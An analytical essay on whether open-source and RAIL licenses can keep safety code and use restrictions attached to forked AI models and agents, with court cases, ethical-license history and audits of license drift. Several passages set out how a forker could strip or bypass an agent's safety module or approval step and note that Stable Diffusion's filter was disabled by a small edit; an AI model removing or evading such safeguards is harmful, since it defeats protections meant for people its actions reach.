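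The case reached the appeals court twice. In February 2022 a panel upheld an early order against the defendants and held that recipients could remove only restrictions "added by an upstream licensee to the original work." That decision is unpublished and is not precedent (Mitchell, 2022). In 2024, after a trial, the district court ordered the defendants to pay $597,000. Suhy appealed, and the Free Software Foundation (2025) filed a brief on the proper reading of the AGPL. According to Kühn, an expert witness for the defense, the parties then dismissed the appeal. The appeals court therefore set no precedent, and Neo4j's win in the trial court does not bind other courts.

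A similar dispute began in 2026 after Nextcloud and IONOS forked the office program OnlyOffice to make Euro-Office. OnlyOffice's owner had licensed the program under the AGPL with added terms that required distributors to keep its logo but gave them no right to use its trademarks. Nextcloud's *Euro-Office* calls this an impossible situation, because distributors would have to display something they had no right to use. Nextcloud says the fork kept a valid warranty disclaimer and dropped the logo requirement because it was a further restriction.

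ONLYOFFICE's *Open Letter to the Euro-Office Team* (2026) defends the logo as an "author attribution," a phrase the AGPL doesn't define. It treats guidance the Free Software Foundation published in January 2026 as a later interpretation, not part of the license. Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice* reports that the foundation rejected the company's position in April. Kühn agrees with the foundation but says it takes courage to exercise the right to remove a term, because the companies that add such terms tend to be the ones that sue. In mid-April he was still describing a lawsuit as a possibility.

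### "You may not remove the safety module"

Suppose a developer publishes an agent under the AGPL and adds "You may not remove the safety module" to the license file. A forker wants to delete the module and offer the agent to the public.

On the Free Software Foundation's reading, the added sentence isn't one of the six permitted kinds of term, so the forker may remove it and then delete the module. They must still offer the source, keep the copyright notices and state that they changed the program.

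Under the trial court's reading in the Neo4j case, the sentence binds the forker because the original owner added it. A forker who deleted the module would lose their permission, and the developer could sue for infringement. If the forker advertised the result as an ordinary AGPL version of the agent, they could also face a false advertising claim, as Suhy did.

The forker would still have ways around the sentence. They could leave the module's files in place but never run them, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as removal. They could start from a release from before the developer added the sentence, because the AGPL's permissions are irrevocable for people who follow its conditions. They could also rewrite the code, which takes much less work with coding agents.

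The trial court's reading also helps the developer only if they own the whole program. A developer who has merged other people's AGPL contributions is a licensee of those contributions, and section 10 forbids licensees from adding restrictions. To add them, the developer would need broader rights from every contributor. Many companies ask contributors to sign agreements granting those rights, but small projects often don't.

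| Who added the sentence | If recipients may strip any added restriction | If the original owner's restrictions bind |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who owns the whole program | The forker may delete the module | The forker may not delete it |
| A developer who merged others' AGPL code without broader rights | The forker may delete the module | The forker has a good argument for deleting it |
| Someone who forked the agent and doesn't own the original | The next forker may delete the module | The next forker may delete the module |

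The last row matters for forks that tighten the rules. On either reading, the AGPL gives the maker of such a fork no way to make later forkers keep the added controls, at least where those controls are part of the forked program. GPLv2 might suit the original developer better, since it has no removal clause and, by Kühn's account, left users with the strictest interpretation.

The developer would have a stronger legal position with terms from the permitted list. They could refuse to license the agent's name and require forkers to mark modified versions as different from the original. A forker could still remove the module but couldn't present the result as the original agent, so users would at least know that somebody had changed it.

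The developer might instead have the module display a notice and demand that forkers preserve it, but that would protect at most the notice. Even if ONLYOFFICE is right that a logo counts as an attribution, a forker could keep the logo on the screen and delete the checks behind it.

### Truth Social's source code

A dispute that never reached court showed both the strengths and the limits of the AGPL. In October 2021 Donald Trump's media company announced a social network called Truth Social. People quickly found a test version online and recognized it as Mastodon, which is licensed under the AGPL. The site didn't offer its source, and its terms of service called the code proprietary. Rochko, Mastodon's founder, wrote to the company to ask for the source, and Software Freedom Conservancy publicly warned that the company had 30 days to comply. In November the company posted an archive of its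 modified code.

Rochko could not have used the AGPL to ask for anything more. Truth Social's operators decided who could post and what to remove, and their early terms banned users from disparaging the site. Gab was also free to run Mastodon's code as long as it shared its changes. A source archive shows little about moderation, which depends largely on staff decisions and on settings that operators keep on their own servers.

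Copyright law doesn't clearly rule out a license that requires a forker to keep a safety module. The reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* would seem to apply to that condition as well as to one about authors' names, since both restrict how people may copy and change the program. A condition on how people use the program is more doubtful. In 2010 a US appeals court considered a ban on bots in the online game World of Warcraft. It held that breaking such a rule infringes copyright only if the rule is connected to one of the author's exclusive rights, such as copying, and that playing with a bot infringed none of them. A ban on deleting the module is therefore more likely to be enforceable through copyright than a ban on using the agent to harass people, though the author might still enforce the second ban as a contract.

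The main obstacle to preserving behavioral constraints through copyleft is that the GPL was designed to let users remove whatever they dislike. Developers who want a rule of conduct to bind forkers therefore need a different license, such as an ethical-source one. Under the AGPL, people who use a public fork without the safety module can demand the fork's source code, but they can't make the forker restore the module.

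## Licenses that forbid harmful uses or the removal of code

A developer can try to protect a behavioral constraint with a license that forbids harmful uses of the program or the removal of specific code. Bans on harmful use are older. The early ones did more to keep programs out of other people's projects than to keep them from dangerous users.

### "Good, not Evil"

Douglas Crockford, who popularized the JSON data format, published code for handling it under the MIT license with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" (SPDX, *JSON License*).

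Debian and Fedora, two Linux distributions that accept only free software into their main collections, refused the license. Reichle-Schmehl (2010), in *Bug#585468*, reported a serious defect in a Debian package because one file contained the sentence. In 2012 Fedora's legal team told packagers not to update a JSON library to newer versions because an "unenforceable clause" had made the whole work non-free. One Debian developer protested that the sentence was a joke, and that Debian could simply declare all use of Debian to be not evil. The reply, in Debian's *use of json.org in biojava3-ws* (2012), was that the project's legal mailing list had discussed the license many times and always found it non-free. Google had also refused to allow the license on its code-hosting site. Debian's package checker now reports the sentence as an error, according to Debian's *Lintian tag*.

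Other projects replaced the code. Trac's developers, who make a project-management program, switched to another JSON parser in less than two months, according to the blog Gramblings of a Gal. A complaint to the developers of JSHint, a tool that checks JavaScript, drew 79 comments and stayed open for years. Bourg (2014) found in *Bug#721072* that Crockford himself had made an exception in 2006, when he released a version under the Apache license so that one project could include it, and that another library's author apparently relied on that version to drop the sentence in 2009.

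There is no sign that the sentence ever stopped anyone from doing evil. Volunteers spent a good deal of time dealing with it, because they were the people who read licenses carefully and felt bound by them.

### Lerna and Anti-996

Lerna is a tool for managing large JavaScript projects. In August 2018 one of its lead developers, Jamie Kyle, changed its MIT license to exclude organizations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Vice reported that the new text named 16 of them, including Microsoft, Palantir, Amazon and Johns Hopkins University. They couldn't buy an exemption and, according to Packt, would have to publicly end their contracts with the agency before they could use Lerna under the new license.

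The change lasted about a day. The maintainer who reversed it apologized for supporting an "unenforceable clause" and called its effect "almost 100% negative," in a statement reproduced in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*. At least one contributor had asked the project to remove all his code, according to Meeker's *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens* (2018).

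The exclusion would have been easy to escape anyway. Ortega Froysa (2018) pointed out in *Mixing floss and politics* that anyone could host a copy under a different license. That was true at least of every version already released under the MIT license, which the 16 organizations could have kept using and improving.

The Anti-996 License grew out of a March 2019 protest on GitHub against the "996" schedule at Chinese technology companies, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. It lets anyone use a program if they obey the labor laws that apply to them, or core international labor standards where no such laws exist. It also forbids employers from pressuring staff to give up their rights. The protest's repository gained more than 200,000 stars within weeks, but far fewer projects adopted the license, and there seems to be no reliable count.

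China's highest court declared the 996 schedule illegal in August 2021, but nothing suggests that the license contributed to this. The license also had the same legal weakness as Lerna's. An employer's working hours have nothing to do with copying or changing a program, so under the reasoning in the World of Warcraft case, a developer could hardly sue over them for copyright infringement.

### The Hippocratic License

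Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in September 2019. The first version was the MIT license plus a ban on activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of underprivileged people, as Brasseur (2019) quotes it. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, objected in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work* (2019) that the license contradicted itself. He argued that good free software takes business from companies that sell proprietary software, so those companies become economically underprivileged and the software has harmed them.

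By early October, the wording had changed. The version that Boing Boing (2019) quoted no longer mentioned the underprivileged and tied the forbidden harm to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This solved Perens's puzzle but created others. Mitchell (2020), in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0*, a lawyer's review of a later version, reads some of the declaration's articles as license terms. Article 16 says that men and women of full age have the right to marry, which leaves unclear whether the license allows a government to use the software to reject applications from same-sex couples. Article 24 gives everyone a right to rest and paid holidays, and it is just as unclear what a programmer must do to comply.

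Version 3.0 came out in October 2021. The Organization for Ethical Source, which Ehmke founded, wrote it with Corporate Accountability Lab, a human-rights group. The new license is much longer, and adopters can add optional modules on particular subjects. According to the organization, adopters can assemble their version on a website that explains each clause in plain language. If a court strikes out one clause, the rest stays in force. The license also tries to give victims of human rights abuses a right to sue.

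The license's sponsors say hundreds of projects have adopted it, including Animate.css, a popular library of web animations. Those projects are a very small share of open software, though a single widely used library can reach many people.

Ehmke's license is not open source by the usual definition because it restricts fields of endeavor, which that definition forbids. Perens traces this rule to the license of SPICE, a circuit simulator, which once barred the South African police from using the program. The police had no use for one, so the ban was symbolic, but it kept SPICE out of Debian's main collection. This failure led Perens to write the rules against discrimination.

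Ehmke replied that the definition is "horribly dated" because it prevents developers from making sure that fascists don't use their work. Mitchell (2019) offers some support in *OSD wontfix*, complaining that nobody had revised the definition for more than a decade while people kept proposing ethical licenses. Brasseur sympathized with Ehmke's aims and thought the text made a perfectly good proprietary license. Much of this quarrel is about who may use the words "open source," but it has practical effects because distributions and company lawyers use the definition to decide which software to accept.

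One objection to such terms is that a government bent on torture will ignore any license, including the Hippocratic License. The Organization for Ethical Source, which sponsors the license, accepts most of this. It writes in *The Hippocratic License* that the license can't prevent abuses outright and can only "create friction" that makes them more expensive for contractors, much as layered security measures slow an attacker without stopping every attack. Its example is Palantir's use of open-source software in its work for ICE.

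A large contractor has lawyers who check licenses, so it might well avoid a program with such a term. But it would presumably then use a different program, and the term would only have put it to the trouble of switching. The JSON license's history also suggests that much of the inconvenience falls on scrupulous people who were never going to do harm.

### How a RAIL license works

Ethical terms have spread much further among AI models than among ordinary software, mostly through Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The RAIL Initiative, which publishes them, defines them as licenses that restrict how people may use a model, program or other AI product. Some are proprietary or allow only research. OpenRAIL licenses let people use, change and redistribute the product free of charge as long as they follow the restrictions and pass them on.

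The license that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, shows how this works.

1. The developer attaches a list of forbidden uses to the license. It includes breaking the law, harassing people, spreading false information in order to harm others, and giving medical advice.
2. Anyone may download the model and retrain it, say to draw in the style of old engravings. The license treats the retrained model as a derivative, so the list applies to it too.
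3. If the person who retrained it shares the result or lets others use it over the internet, they must put the same restrictions into their own license or terms of service as an enforceable provision, and tell users about them.
4. Whoever receives the engraving model has the same duties, and so does everyone after them.

Like copyleft licenses, OpenRAIL licenses require people to pass terms on, but they preserve a list of forbidden uses rather than access to the code. Someone who changes an OpenRAIL model can sell it under their own terms and keep the training code secret, provided they keep that list.

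| | AGPL | OpenRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| What a forker must pass on | The same license, with the source code | The list of forbidden uses |
| May the forker keep the changes secret? | Not from people who receive the program or use it over a network | Yes |
| May people use the result for any purpose? | Yes | No |
| May the forker delete a safety check? | Yes | Yes, unless the license has a separate term against it |

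Stable Diffusion's developers released it with a filter that blacked out sexual images, and users could switch the filter off with a small edit. The license did not forbid that edit, only certain uses of the model. Its requirement to pass on the restrictions covers the model and its derivatives but not the accompanying source code, which contained the filter.

The same would be true of an agent under a typical RAIL license. A forker could remove the approval step and send the fork to a thousand people without breaching the license. A recipient who then used it to harass someone would be in breach.

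Some RAIL clauses fit agents fairly well. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) describes an online tool that assembles RAIL licenses from a menu of 25 clauses, ten of them mandatory. One mandatory clause forbids letting a system interact autonomously with a person, in text or audio, unless the person knows it isn't human and has agreed. Another forbids fully automated decisions that create binding obligations. If an agent scaffold's license included these clauses, they would restrict a fork that writes to strangers or signs contracts. People made 308 licenses with the tool in about 14 months, and nearly half covered source code, so some developers want such terms for programs as well as models.

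### How many models carry these terms

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted licenses on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They repeated the count on a much larger collection in a later study.

| Date | Models under RAIL licenses | Share of models with a stated license |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
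| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models under these licenses nearly doubled after January 2024, but their share halved because the total number of licensed models grew almost fourfold. The real fall in share may be larger, because the two studies counted licenses differently. The 2024 study counted Llama 2's license, which also restricts use, separately from RAIL, while the 2025 study says it makes no distinction between RAIL and other licenses with such clauses. McDuff and colleagues describe the result as growing adoption, which is true of the number of models but not of their share.

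Many of these models are small experiments with few users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Roughly one in five came with rules about its use: 17.8 percent had a custom license with use restrictions built in, and another 3.4 percent, Google's Gemma models, had a separate use policy. Permissive licenses covered 61.4 percent.

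The early growth owed a lot to Stable Diffusion. Image generators were the most common type of model under RAIL licenses in January 2024, which suggests that many people used the license because the model they had started from required it. That would be the duty to pass terms on doing its job, at least on paper. (How often people drop the terms along the way is a matter for the license audits.)

Some original developers have since dropped the restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with a list of forbidden uses, then released R1 under the MIT license. The Allen Institute for AI moved its Dolma dataset from a license with use restrictions to an open one. McDuff and colleagues think developers are torn about using such clauses, partly because nobody has standardized them or tested them in court.

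### Objections from the free-software side

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation's complaint that the licenses don't require developers to release what users need to control a model, such as the training data and source code. A company could therefore use one to look responsible while keeping its users dependent. The foundation would rather address injustice through copyleft and public support for free tools.

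This seems a fair criticism of how companies advertise such licenses, but a weak argument against the restrictions themselves. The MIT license doesn't require anyone to release source code either, and the foundation accepts it as a free license. A developer could also write a RAIL license that requires the source to be released.

McDuff and colleagues, who support RAIL, write that researchers who can't afford custom legal agreements often have to choose between publishing with no restrictions and not publishing at all. They also say that laws are slow to arrive, and that a developer may know about a danger no legislator has considered. For example, a translation system that makes frequent errors is harmless for casual reading but dangerous for medical documents.

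Stallman's more practical objection is that restrictions pile up. If every developer banned whatever they disliked, an operating system would contain some programs that people couldn't use to process meat and others they couldn't use for military work. Before each task, a user would have to check the licenses of hundreds of components. He expects most people would give up and use proprietary systems.

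The main argument for standard clauses in the 2024 RAIL study is that licenses are hard to combine. According to the study, a product built from several RAIL components will probably have to follow the strictest of their terms, and a GPL component may rule out an OpenRAIL license for the whole product. By 2025 the IEEE had published a standard, and the wording of different licenses overlapped a good deal, yet half of the people who used the license tool customized the clauses. Agent scaffolds typically depend on many other packages, so combining licenses would be harder for them than for a model, which is mostly one large file.

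### Whether a court would enforce an ethical clause

No court seems to have enforced an ethical clause in a software or model license, and no settlement over one seems to have become public. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) knew of no developer that had tried to enforce its responsible-use terms in court, even where misuse was obvious. They regard sexual images made without the subject's consent as a perfect test case. Almost all open image generators have license terms that would forbid such images, and many people have made them anyway, but no developer has sued.

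The closest examples of enforcement relied on grounds other than these license restrictions. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, then gave up as copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of real people. That suit rests on state law and could have been brought even if the models had no license.

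Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers hold back because their legal position is weak. Open licenses rely on copyright, which may not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work. The people who train a model choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just that, because they only specify how to turn an input into an output.

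Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no human writes it directly either. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of training data, but most developers don't own the data, and collecting everything available on the internet involves little creative selection. A developer could also train a model to memorize some of the developer's own writing and claim copyright in that. It would then be arguing that models contain copies of their training data, which authors and publishers also argue when they sue AI companies.

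These arguments concern US law, and no court had ruled on them when Henderson and Lemley wrote. If the arguments are right, someone who copies a model and ignores its license doesn't infringe anything, and the developer has to rely on contract law.

A contract binds only people who agreed to it. Somebody who clicks "I accept" before downloading a model has probably agreed to its terms, but somebody who gets the file from a friend may not have. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been skeptical of terms presented only through a link. Many use policies don't appear in the documentation that comes with the model. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright doesn't protect. Those courts might be more willing to enforce a ban on harmful use than a ban on copying, though the law is unsettled.

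An agent's developers are better placed in one respect, because people write much of a scaffold's code, and copyright clearly covers what they write. But a ban on harassing people with an agent restricts how the code is used, so a court may treat it as a mere promise, like the ban on bots in World of Warcraft. The developer would then have to show a loss of their own, even though the harm fell on someone else.

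A victim of a prohibited use usually can't sue under the license. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License tries to change this by giving victims their own claim. Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021) presents this as one of the license's main advances. The Organization for Ethical Source concedes that some clauses are "more experimental than others." A victim would first have to find out that the abuser had used a program under this license, and then persuade a court that the license is a contract made partly for the victim's benefit. Software Freedom Conservancy is making a similar argument for television buyers in the Vizio case, and a win there might help.

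Detecting violations may be the hardest part of enforcing these licenses. Existing tools can find copies of a licensed program, but McDuff and colleagues say that tools for checking how people use it are "severely lacking." A developer could find a thousand forks of an agent without knowing which ones people were using for fraud.

### Clauses against removing part of a program

A ban on removing code avoids some of these problems. Copyright covers it more clearly than a ban on harmful uses, and anyone can see whether a public fork still contains the code.

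Companies mostly use such bans to protect their names and logos. Dify, a platform for building AI applications and agents, has a modified Apache license that forbids people who use its web interface from removing or changing the logo or copyright information. In spring 2025, the developers of Open WebUI, a popular chat interface for AI models, added a similar term to their permissive license. Users may remove or replace the program's branding only if their installation has no more than 50 users in a 30-day period, or if they have written permission or a paid license. Earlier versions stayed under the old terms, so anyone who forks one of them can still change the branding.

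The added terms in Dify's and Open WebUI's licenses probably bind forkers more firmly than OnlyOffice's logo requirement, because both projects started from permissive licenses, which lack the AGPL's clause letting recipients remove added restrictions.

No well-known agent project seems to have used this kind of term to protect safety code. A developer could adapt Open WebUI's wording fairly easily, replacing "branding" with "the approval step and the code that enforces it." The program would then no longer count as open source, and distributions would probably reject it. Companies accept these drawbacks to protect a logo because it brings them customers, but they have less reason to accept them for a safety module that mostly protects strangers.

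A law can give licensors a reason to impose and enforce such terms, and California has passed one for a narrow case. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden marks into the content their systems produce, so that people can identify it later. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to preserve this ability. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed it, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

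This is a state-backed clause against removing a safety feature. The licensee's duty to stop is in the statute as well as the contract, so whether the provider owns a copyright in the weights may matter less. However, the Act does little about a person who got the model from an anonymous copy, because the provider has to know about the change before it can revoke the license. The Act also covers only the marking of content, so a forker who deletes an agent's approval step would not violate it.

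A ban on removal would be harder to enforce for an agent's safety module than for a logo. Open WebUI's developers can spot a missing logo by visiting a public website. An agent without its approval step looks the same from outside as one that still has it, so if the owner never publishes the modified code, the agent's original developers may not learn of the deletion until the agent causes harm.

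## What audits of open-weight model licenses found

Several groups of researchers have counted how often a model's license terms, including the restrictions that RAIL licenses require people to pass on, carry over to the next repository. They call it license drift when someone builds on a model or dataset and releases the result under a less restrictive license than the original.

### From model to program

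Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, carried out the largest audit of how licenses pass from models to programs. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, up to April 22, 2025, and traced the popular models into 136,375 GitHub repositories.

They linked models to programs in four steps:

1. They selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face.
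2. They searched GitHub for Python files that contained a model's full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base," and found about 1.16 million.
3. They analyzed each file's structure to check that working code loaded the model and that the name didn't just appear in a comment. For this they used some 11,000 known ways of loading a model.
4. They ran ScanCode, a tool that recognizes license texts, on each repository's license and notice files.

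At the end they had 6,999 models that somebody's code used. (The study gives 136,375 as the number of repositories both before and after the third step, so either the check removed none or one of the figures is wrong.)

Jewitt and colleagues then sorted the licenses into categories, including machine-learning licenses, which are RAIL and similar licenses written for models. They used a table of rules to determine whether the licenses of each linked model and program were compatible. By these rules, 128,568 of the 362,424 links, or 35.5 percent, were violations. In 84.9 percent of the violations, the model had a machine-learning license and the program had a permissive one.

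When a model had a machine-learning license, the program using it had one too in only 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 25.3 percent for copyleft licenses. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that developers treat models with complicated restrictions as if they were ordinary permissive libraries.

### Three violation rates for the same links

The same study also applied two other sets of rules, one from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant and one from an earlier study of models in GitHub projects, with very different results.

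| Link | Rules of Jewitt and colleagues | EU rules | Earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to program | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to program | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the gap in the middle row arises because Jewitt and colleagues judge it a violation when a program under a permissive license uses a model under a machine-learning license. Without those 109,214 links, their rate would be 5.3 percent, not far from the EU figure.

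They attribute the lower figures to a defect in the older rules, which were designed for conventional software. They are partly right, because a table that omits RAIL can't detect a breach of it. But they also say that machine-learning licenses commonly require a program to include the model's terms "even if the application's own code is under a different license." So releasing the code under an MIT license is not a violation if the model's terms are included.

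Comparing license categories doesn't show whether developers kept a model's license terms. A developer might write a web page for an image generator, put the code under the MIT license and include the model's license in a separate file. This complies with the model's license, but the audit could still record a change from a machine-learning license to a permissive one. The audit would also miss terms passed on outside the license and notice files, such as on a website.

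Probably few of these developers had to pass on anything, also because of how the models are downloaded. When a program that loads a model by name first runs, it usually downloads the model from Hugging Face to the user's computer. The developer hasn't distributed a copy of the model, and the user can find the license on the model's page. A company that runs the program as a service open to the public does have to pass on a RAIL license's restrictions, but it would normally do so in its terms of service.

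The 35.5 percent figure is better understood as the share of links worth checking for violations. The true violation rate could be far lower, and nobody can determine it from license categories alone.

### What the 0.4 percent means

The 0.4 percent figure means that the license in a program's repository was rarely of the same kind as the model's, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone puts a machine-learning license on Python code. It doesn't show that developers removed the model's terms in the other 99.6 percent of cases, or that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. The study's totals show how common each kind of license was in the repositories overall.

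| License category | Program's license matches the model's | Share of all licenses found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Noncommercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |

About nine in ten licenses in the repositories were permissive, which is close to the 91.9 percent survival rate for permissive licenses. Most developers probably chose a license for their code without considering the model's. The copyleft survival rate is about four times copyleft's overall share of licenses, and the machine-learning rate is about twice its share. This comparison is rough because one repository can contain several licenses, but it makes the difference between 0.4 and 25.3 percent much less striking.

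The contrast is also uneven because the GPL can require a whole program to be under the GPL, in which case complying means using a matching license, whereas a RAIL license does not require the code that calls the model to use the same license.

The 0.4 percent figure does show that RAIL licenses seldom appear in the files where people look for them. Someone who reads only a program's license file will typically find MIT or Apache terms and no sign that separate rules apply to the model.

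### From model to model

The duty to pass on license terms applies most clearly to people who retrain a model and publish the result, because they are distributing a modified copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and arranged them into family trees, in which each retrained model is the child of the model it came from.

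The license changed in 14.98 percent of the 320,065 cases in which a child could inherit its parent's license, so about 85 percent of children kept it. That is far higher than the 0.4 percent for programs, but the 85 percent covers all licenses, and the rate for restrictive ones alone may be lower.

Even with a loss of 15 percent per generation, only about 44 percent of lineages would still have the original license after five generations, under the same assumptions as the earlier survival calculation.

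License changes mostly went in one direction. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fit the changes, and 84 percent of changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Google's Gemma license came first, followed by the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licenses and two RAIL licenses, with Apache 2.0 well down the list. The Gemma license requires people who share a derivative to give recipients a copy of the license, yet when it was replaced, the replacement was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of its restrictions on use.

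Laufer and colleagues call this drift counterintuitive, because people loosened the terms even where doing so might breach the model's original license. They suggest that market pressure and developers' habits favor openness, and that these outweigh the fear of legal action.

Google writes the Gemma license for its own models, and hardly anyone else has a reason to use it. Models derived from a Gemma model can switch to Apache, but the reverse almost never happens, which explains part of the pattern because changes involving the Gemma license were bound to run mostly one way. Still, people changed licenses they were supposed to pass on surprisingly often.

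Carelessness may explain some of that. Laufer and colleagues also found that a child model's card, the page that describes the model, was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 percent of derivative models had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. Someone who lets a tool write the card may not have made a decision about the license.

### Missing labels and missing texts

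All these counts depend on what uploaders entered. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the license fields were empty. They trained a classifier to predict missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, and applied it to 167,089 models with incomplete records.

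The number of traceable license histories more than doubled, from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of license patterns judged incompatible rose only slightly, from 34.8 to 36.8 percent. The most common problem was a change from noncommercial to commercial terms.

This is mildly reassuring for the other audits, since it suggests that the labeled models aren't wildly unrepresentative. But the classifier learned from labeled models, so it would tend to reproduce their patterns in the unlabeled ones. A predicted license also grants no permissions, because it is only a guess at what the uploader would have written.

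A dataset, model or program can also have a license label but lack the license text and copyright notice that even permissive licenses require people to pass on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) took supply chains in which all three had permissive labels and searched the files of each for these documents.

| | Number checked | Full license text | Text and copyright notice |
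|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Programs | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, seven had both documents. The repository for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model labeled Apache, didn't include the full license text, so developers of the 907 programs in the audit that used the model couldn't have copied the text from there.

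Jewitt and colleagues suggest that GitHub and Hugging Face encourage different habits. Developers on GitHub expect to find a license file among the program's files. An uploader to Hugging Face typically names the license in a line at the top of the model card, and the site doesn't check that the license text is included.

They call the practice permissive washing and warn that people who rely on such a label may have no valid permission. That risk seems small when the model's owner applied the label, since an owner who advertises a model as MIT-licensed would have trouble suing people who relied on that. It is more serious when someone else applied the label.

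Of the 2,104 links from the few models with complete documents to programs, 121 (5.75 percent) involved a program that contained the model's copyright notice. The search matched only exact wording, so it may have missed rephrased credits. As in the earlier audit, many of these programs probably only tell the user's computer to download the model, and it is unclear whether their developers were required to include a notice.

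*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure in the 2026 audits, with at least one license conflict in 52 percent of the supply chains it examined. The study traced 12,180 GitHub repositories to 3,988 models and 708 datasets. Its broad definition of a conflict includes chains in which a component has no license and chains in which an MIT program uses an Apache model, though developers routinely combine those two licenses.

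Wang and colleagues, unlike the other auditors, contacted the developers responsible. They reported 60 conflicts, and by the time of writing developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Six of the confirmed cases involved licenses written for AI, such as Llama 2's. Developers may have disputed the other 49 reports or never read them, so the result doesn't establish an error rate. It does show that some developers broke the terms by mistake and were willing to fix the problem.

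### Use policies and model cards

A model's developer can weaken a restriction before anyone reuses the model. Alibaba releases its Qwen models under permissive licenses, mostly Apache 2.0, and has published a separate usage policy that neither the licenses nor the model cards mention. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues studied.

Chae and colleagues argue that a list of forbidden uses posted on a website has little force when the model is under the Apache license. The license grants broad rights to use and change the work and sets the conditions for redistributing it, so a separate policy can't add restrictions. Somebody who retrains Qwen and shares the result without the policy has probably not breached any terms. An audit of license labels would record that the new model kept the Apache license, even though the restrictions never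 reached its users.

One proposal combines a license written for models, a standard use policy and a safety card. The card would list the earlier models a model descends from, the source of its safety training and its safety test results, which would help developers understand what they are building on. Almost all of the 500 models already had some kind of card, so the format is familiar.

If retrained models have cards half as long as their parents', a voluntary safety card would probably also get shorter when the model is retrained. Hugging Face could automatically copy the relevant fields to each derivative, which would be more dependable than asking every uploader to copy them.

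### Names and credit

Some model licenses impose requirements that outsiders can check. Since Llama 3, Meta's licenses have required people who build on a Llama model to display a "Built with" notice and to start the name of any derived model with "Llama." MiniMax has used a license with nearly the same two requirements, but with its own name.

Compliance with the naming rule is uneven. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B follows it by starting with "Llama". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B puts the word in the middle, even though DeepSeek's distilled models remain subject to the licenses of the models they came from, as Chae and colleagues point out. Meta doesn't appear to have taken public action over a name, so there is no settlement or ruling to show whether the rule is enforceable. None of the audits measured compliance with the rule, though a researcher could do so from a list of model names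 and their parent models.

The best-known dispute over credit concerned Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license, with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the model's name in its interface (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kimi K2.5 came with a similar condition.

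In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a widely used coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying which model it was built on. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that recorded it. The model name in the requests included "kimi-k2p5." Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and the company soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so the discovery depended on an oversight.

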